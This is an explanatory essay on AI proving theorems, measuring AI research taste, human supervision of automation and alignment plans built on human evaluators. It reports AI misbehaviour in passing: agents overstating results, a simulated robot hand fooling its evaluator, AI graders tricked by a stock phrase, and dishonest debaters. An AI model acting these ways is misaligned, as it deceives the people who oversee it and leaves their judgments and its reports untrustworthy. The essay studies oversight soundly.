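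The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem, which involves counting points on curves. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every point he wanted to count, and zero *m* times over at each one. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so the number of points *N* must satisfy

*N* ≤ *D* / *m*

The more often the zeros repeat, the tighter the limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so nobody had been able to use the method on the primes.

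Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and says he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. He and Claude then tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me" from about that point.

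This account comes from one person, who works for the company that sells Claude. But it matches what Alpöge admits, which is that he had not yet mastered large parts of the proof when he released it (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The proof refutes any claim that machines cannot do the hardest mathematics, but it gives less evidence about their taste in choosing problems. Riemann had posed the question, and Alpöge had hoped to work on it since his student days. Choosing the simplified setting took a good deal of judgment, unlike choosing the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Alpöge says he steered the work from that setting to the primes.

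### Checking 17 million lines

Human reviewers had been unable to fully check very long proofs before. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all of it. Even an ordinary proof can take months or years to understand well enough to be confident in it, as Anthropic noted when it described a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

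Alpöge published no paper because a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released it only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments.

Nine days before the checks finished, Buzzard wrote down four questions to ask of AI-made Lean proofs, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day after the release.

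| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found a match |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted it |

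Only the first question required people to read any mathematics, and they had read it before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit his argument.

The checking programs might have had bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove something would exploit a bug instead. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The checker was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

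AI also did some of the checking. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code to run his own tests. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version less than 0.5% as long, which also passed.

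People no longer have to judge whether each step of a proof written in Lean is correct, but they still want to know why the theorem is true. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. AI has not been reliably good at explaining, either. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that a paper Alpöge had written with Claude in August, on a different problem, was "so poorly written" that he complained about it. Even with a perfect explanation, mathematicians would still have to understand the theorem themselves.

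### Why tasks with a checkable answer fell first

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in every hundred attempts. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Without such a program, somebody has to find about three good answers among 300. A model's attempts are never fully independent, so the real chance of success is lower, but a reliable check that takes little effort still makes a poor solver useful. Developers also use these checks in training, rewarding the attempts that pass.

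Mathematics in Lean suits this method almost perfectly. Software suits it partly, because a test can show that a program gives the right output, but not that the customer wanted that output or that another programmer can maintain the code. Brooks drew a similar distinction in 1986. Research suits it least, since the value of a question may take years to become clear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. How soon AI becomes very good at improving AI depends on how much of AI research can be tested this way.

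### Measuring research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure one part of taste, the ability to design experiments on a given problem and draw the right conclusions. To separate this from coding skill, they divided the work between two AI systems. The model under test described experiments but could not run any code. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code and reported the results. The researchers did not tell this model whether its instructions came from a person or a machine.

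They used eight new tasks from AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard. To compare a model with that standard, Jaffe and Sherburn took a score that both had reached and calculated

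multiplier = expert's computing hours ÷ model's computing hours

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

So on these tasks the model chose experiments better than good human researchers. Only about three of the 24 experts worked on each task, so the results don't show that the model would beat the best of all 24 on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, clear scores. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

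The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation, an omission that would matter more in messier research. Neither the experts' submissions nor the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component that was new to the literature, so on this evidence people have no advantage in originality, at least within 40 hours.

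### Open-ended research

Models did much worse when they had to direct a whole project themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their write-ups overstated the results. But the test covered only one invention, and it compared the agents with a successful human attempt, when most human attempts to invent a training method also fail.

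In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents tackle the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus computing for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed large amounts of literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents kept it and added caveats to the paper. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

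Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict its outcome. Nine of the eleven who answered the engineering question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which might have made them hard to please. However, a second model made similar mistakes on one of the papers. The agents in the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 in TasteVal, not far below the experts. So the same model could pick sensible experiments when someone else had defined success, but fail when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

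Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested the choice of experiments more directly. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed five small follow-up experiments at a time and ranked them. Other AI systems then ran every experiment, and AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiments the models had written down first. The auditors were AI systems too, so it is also uncertain how well they can tell which experiments are best.

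Even so, claims that machines lack taste may not last long. In February a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over his own work to AI. It failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models scored 65 per cent on a broader set of the group's tasks, including planning research projects.

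### Unaided work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research work without help. In October, the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they assign harder ones as the agents improve, these figures understate the progress.

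Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure counts any human involvement, which could be as little as an engineer correcting one instruction. It is evidence that people are still involved, but not that they do much of the work.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four leading laboratories and saw no sign that any laboratory let them decide what to research or how to spend its budget. Both can be true if most "directional decisions" are small, such as which experiment to run next, and people still make the ones that commit the most money.

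### Do people read the code they approve?

Some programmers openly do not review the code that AI writes for them. When Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, he said he accepted all of the AI's changes and no longer read them, though he was talking about throwaway weekend projects. A year later, a team at the security company StrongDM described applying the same idea to serious software. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Instead, the team judges a program by running it through realistic scenarios that the coding agents cannot see.

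Surveys suggest that many others check only some of the time. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, a software company that sells tools for checking code, 96 per cent of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

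The volume of code is part of the problem. The analytics company Faros AI found in 2025 that teams which used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more code changes and spent 91 per cent longer reviewing each one. But reviewing was never as thorough as the claim about checking assumed. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and found that it caught fewer defects than developers expected. One of its main benefits was spreading knowledge of the code through the team, which doesn't happen if nobody reads the code.

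### What people in these jobs do now

Programmers who work with AI agents write specifications, divide the work among the agents, decide what to release, and answer for it when it fails. Mathematicians choose questions, steer the search for a proof, and try to simplify and explain the results. Much of this work draws on experience, and the least experienced people seem to have lost most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared better. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of the fall.

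Fewer people are also being admitted to train as researchers. Fortune reported that PhD admissions at top research universities fell by 15 per cent in 2026, the second annual decline in a row, and that George Washington University's doctoral programme in mathematics would admit no funded students. Tight university budgets could explain this even if AI had no effect.

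## Human supervision of automated systems

In a 1954 book that Autor and colleagues quote, the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that automation would still need human labour. It would require "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men" to plan the work and to design, build, maintain and direct the machines. Programmers who write instructions for AI agents and answer for the results are doing the kind of work he expected automation to create.

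Drucker was broadly right about the numbers. Managers and professionals made up less than a fifth of American workers in 1950 and more than two-fifths in 2024, although the official definitions changed. Software development, which barely existed as an occupation when Drucker wrote, has become a large one. But many of the new professionals are teachers and nurses, whose numbers grew for other reasons. Directing the machines has also created fewer jobs than Drucker suggested, because one person can watch more machines as they improve. Waymo's few remote assistants, for example, serve a fleet of thousands.

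In 1951, three years before Drucker's book, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues studied air traffic control and suggested how to divide work between people and machines. They listed people as better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts for a long time, drawing general conclusions from particular cases, and exercising judgment. Of these abilities, judgment matters most for supervision. They listed machines as better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers used such "Fitts lists" to give each task to whichever side did it better. Fitts was comparing people with the machines of his time, and machines have since become better than people at several of the abilities he listed as human strengths, such as memory.

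### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought that dividing work between people and machines by comparing their abilities was no longer enough, because it ignored what happens to people's abilities afterward. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by.

She starts with the designer, who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. These tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

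The operator then loses practice. An operator who controls a plant every day can move it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

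Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

When an operator has to take over from an automated system, something has already gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Under manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

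Bainbridge's last point applies even to an operator who never gets bored or rusty. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She recommended that a plant stop automatically where it can do so safely, and that operators control it by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, she argued, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

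Bainbridge predicted that there would "always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems", because some tasks would cost too much to automate and the public would not accept high-risk systems without a person in them. These economic, preference and moral limits do not depend on the person being good at the job. The prediction has held fairly well for more than forty years, though robotaxis show that the public will accept at least one risky machine with nobody at the controls.

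She gave few numbers for the loss of skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some from four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics adopted it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

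### Experiments on watching machines

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth, who studied why British radar operators in the Second World War missed submarines. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later one. They were still catching nearly three-quarters at the end, so Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong. But the double steps came every two or three minutes on average, while an operator in a well-run plant may wait months for a real fault.

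In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested automation complacency by having volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to notice when the system missed a fault. They caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. Complacency in this experiment was therefore partly a sensible use of limited attention, because the volunteers had other work and had seen little reason to worry about the system.

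In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when an automatic aid fails to report something that its user can see on the instruments. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent, even though they had the same instruments.

Both experiments used students or other volunteers in a laboratory, but similar problems affect professionals. On 1 June 2009 ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The captain had just gone to rest, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Neither co-pilot recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot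 disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The accident closely matches Bainbridge's account, since the crew took over suddenly, out of practice and without a clear idea of what was wrong. But other crews had coped with the same failure, so the handover made an accident more likely but not inevitable. Flying also became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it. Bainbridge's argument explains why supervisors fail but does not imply that automation does more harm than good.

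### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

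The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. By then, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it did not brake hard even to lessen the impact.

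The operator, who had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times, was looking down until about one second before the impact. A television programme streamed on her phone for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's light supervision of testing as contributing factors.

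Streaming a programme while on duty is misconduct, so the case is a less direct test of vigilance than Mackworth's dial. But Uber relied on the operator while removing other protections. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the collision with that braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit at below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When Uber resumed testing, it kept the factory braking on, put a second operator back in the car, and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for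 several seconds.

### When a person improves the result

An alert, practised supervisor may still make a system worse by overruling it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

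The researchers expressed every comparison on one scale, so that they could combine tests with different kinds of score:

*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but did worse by 0.23 than the better of the two working alone. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever performed better.

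The average conceals a large difference between cases. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design, the same source of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
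| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people misjudged when to trust it. A review is either fake or genuine, so each time people overruled the AI, they either corrected an error or introduced one. The team scored four points lower than the AI alone, so for every 100 reviews, people must have introduced four more errors than they corrected. If they overruled the AI 20 times, for instance, they must have been right 8 times and wrong 12.

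The kind of task mattered too. Teams scored 0.27 below the better partner when people chose between fixed options, and 0.19 above it when people created something, such as text or an image. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results. In creative tasks, the person can often supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision experiments both made the whole decision. The AI's explanations and statements of confidence made no clear difference.

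These experiments mostly used AI from before ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, they found that teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work, so the 0.35 figure is less certain than the 0.53. Still, the same pattern appeared in a set of studies that barely overlaps with the earlier one, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of older AI.

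The result is discouraging for supervision because the better the AI is, the more often a person's corrections will be mistakes. This happened to human partners in freestyle chess. A supervisor can still help in ways the experiments did not measure, such as noticing that the AI is answering the wrong question or that following its advice would be illegal.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents put office workers in the position of Bainbridge's operators. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to these agents, describing an operator who monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. Unlike most of the AI in the pooled experiments, an agent takes actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, so the person may have to stop it in time.

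In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have kept supervising the agent, but moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it looked wrong. The figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

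A month later Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. It responded by having a second AI model make some of these decisions. Users who approve nearly every request get little practice at refusing, though the high approval rate does not prove that they are careless, since most requests are harmless.

Suppose an agent makes ten harmful mistakes in every 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches eight, so two get through. A better agent makes only one such mistake per 1,000 actions, but the supervisor, now less watchful, catches only 30 per cent of them, so an average of 0.7 get through. The work has become safer despite the complacency, but the supervisor now prevents 0.3 mistakes per 1,000 actions instead of eight. If the rare mistakes that remain are also the most serious, the supervisor is least likely to catch the ones that would do the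 most harm.

People may also misjudge how well they are doing. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, partly because they had to check and correct its code, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19 per cent figure is no guide to working speed today. The programmers' mistaken belief is more relevant, because a supervisor who misjudges a tool's value may also misjudge how much checking it needs.

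### What European law asks of the overseer

Lawmakers have continued to give people this role. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world that called for people to oversee algorithms. These policies had two main purposes. One was to catch errors and bias, which depends on whether the overseer is able to catch them. The other was to respect people's dignity by having someone consider each person's circumstances instead of applying a fixed rule. This is a moral limit on automation, so it would apply even to a very accurate algorithm.

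The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the most detailed such rule. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

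- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure

Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits need two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

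Article 14's duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether they work. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards and national bodies needed to apply the Act were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

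Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect problems with the Act's clause on automation bias. It requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, so suppliers may think a warning in the manual is enough. The organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and fatigue, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties. A breach would also be hard to prove, because one bad decision does not show that the overseer was biased, and often there is no agreed right answer. If a hiring system selects 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, the overseer may see discrimination or a fair result from a small group of applicants.

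### Approval without control

Green's more basic objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that the judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So people may follow an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it in ways that add their own bias.

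Green thinks that requiring oversight does harm because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. A man had challenged the use of the score in his case, but the court upheld his sentence because the judge would have given the same one without it. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and that if it can, it needs to be accurate and fair whether or not a judge looks at it.

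Oversight can also move the blame from the people who chose a system to the person told to watch it. In the Uber case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, despite its part in the crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

One reply to Green is that many overseers fail because they lack the training, time or authority that Article 26 requires. Some evidence supports this. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had experienced an automatic aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays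 of real luggage so that screeners have something to find.

Green responds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. That is true, and some of Bahner's participants still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. But such measures can reduce mistakes without eliminating them. The evidence favours practice with real or planted failures over warnings, and gives little support to the idea that enough training lets an overseer make up for a bad system. Green would keep oversight, but he proposes that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its overseers can do their task, and win public approval before it starts.

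The time a person spends reviewing an automated decision is easier to check than how aware they are of what the system is doing. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Officially a doctor had reviewed every rejection, but 1.2 seconds is not long enough to open a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive treatments.

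Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could use such time stamps to judge whether an overseer was paying attention. A stronger test would be to plant known errors among the decisions and count how many the overseer corrects, along with how many correct decisions the overseer wrongly changes. An organisation that has never run such a test does not know whether its overseer improves its decisions.

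## Alignment plans that rely on human evaluators

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In the main laboratories' alignment plans, people serve largely as evaluators, who judge whether a system's output is good in order to train the system or decide whether to release it. An evaluator usually has more time than an operator who must take over in an emergency, but must still be able to tell good work from bad. This has become harder because evaluators once compared short answers, while under some plans they now judge research done by AI agents, including research on alignment.

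### Training on people's choices

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining one. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

Developers train chatbots in much the same way. People compare two answers, *a* and *b*, to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, *r*. The developers model the chance that a person prefers *a* to *b* as

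*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a modest number of human choices can guide training on a vast number of practice answers.

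In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way. Two contractors comparing the same answers agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but shared errors do not. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer about 0.4 higher, and collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

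Christiano's team ran into a simple case of this. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping the object.

### AI graders

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so laboratories soon gave some of the grading to AI. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which people write a short list of principles and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow them. An AI grader then compares pairs of answers, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful, but people supplied little more than the principles to make it harmless.

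AI grading worked well enough that its use spread. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise text using human preferences and another using AI preferences. People liked the two models' summaries about equally, and the researchers estimated that AI grading cost less than a tenth as much as human grading.

AI graders also make mistakes that few people would make, so someone still has to check them. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that several AI graders sometimes marked a mathematics answer correct when it contained only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

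### Critique and debate

Work that is too hard for the people setting the standard remains a problem whether humans or AI do the grading. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. In the simplest method, one model lists the flaws in another's answer and a person checks the list. In tests OpenAI published in 2022, people who saw such critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries.

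Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, debate, in 2018. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which one won. If the answer depends on an argument with a million steps, the critic says which tenth contains an error. When the defender stands by that part, the critic picks out a tenth of it, and they continue in this way. After six rounds they are arguing about a single step, which is all the person has to judge.

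Debate works only if exposing a lie is easier than telling one. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent knew it was wrong but could not say where. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed rules that avoid this in theory, as long as the argument does not depend on tiny differences in probability.

### What the laboratories leave to people

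OpenAI's August 2022 plan was to train models on human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate, and finally train models to do alignment research. In the last stage, human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing research done by AI. OpenAI thought this would work because "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. It also warned that AI helpers could amplify subtle biases, and that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be dangerous.

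In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that was to carry out this plan within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

Google DeepMind's approach, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, also keeps human judgment as the standard. It aims to give a model feedback as close as possible to what a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind the model's output. Critique and debate are meant to supply that understanding. A second line of defence, including monitoring and access limits, is meant to prevent harm if training fails. The approach assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly, so developers can test each method before they depend on it.

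More recent statements focus less on rating answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). These methods can produce far more material than people could read, so people are left mainly to design the tests and decide which results are good enough.

Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, wants some evaluators to come from outside the laboratories. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The first step in his plan was to have evaluators work inside each laboratory with access like an employee's. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed legislation that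 would include them alongside risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development.

All these plans need four things to be true to some degree. People must be able to tell good work from bad, with whatever help they have. They need enough time to examine it. The work must not distort their judgment, and their verdicts must take effect.

### Telling good work from bad

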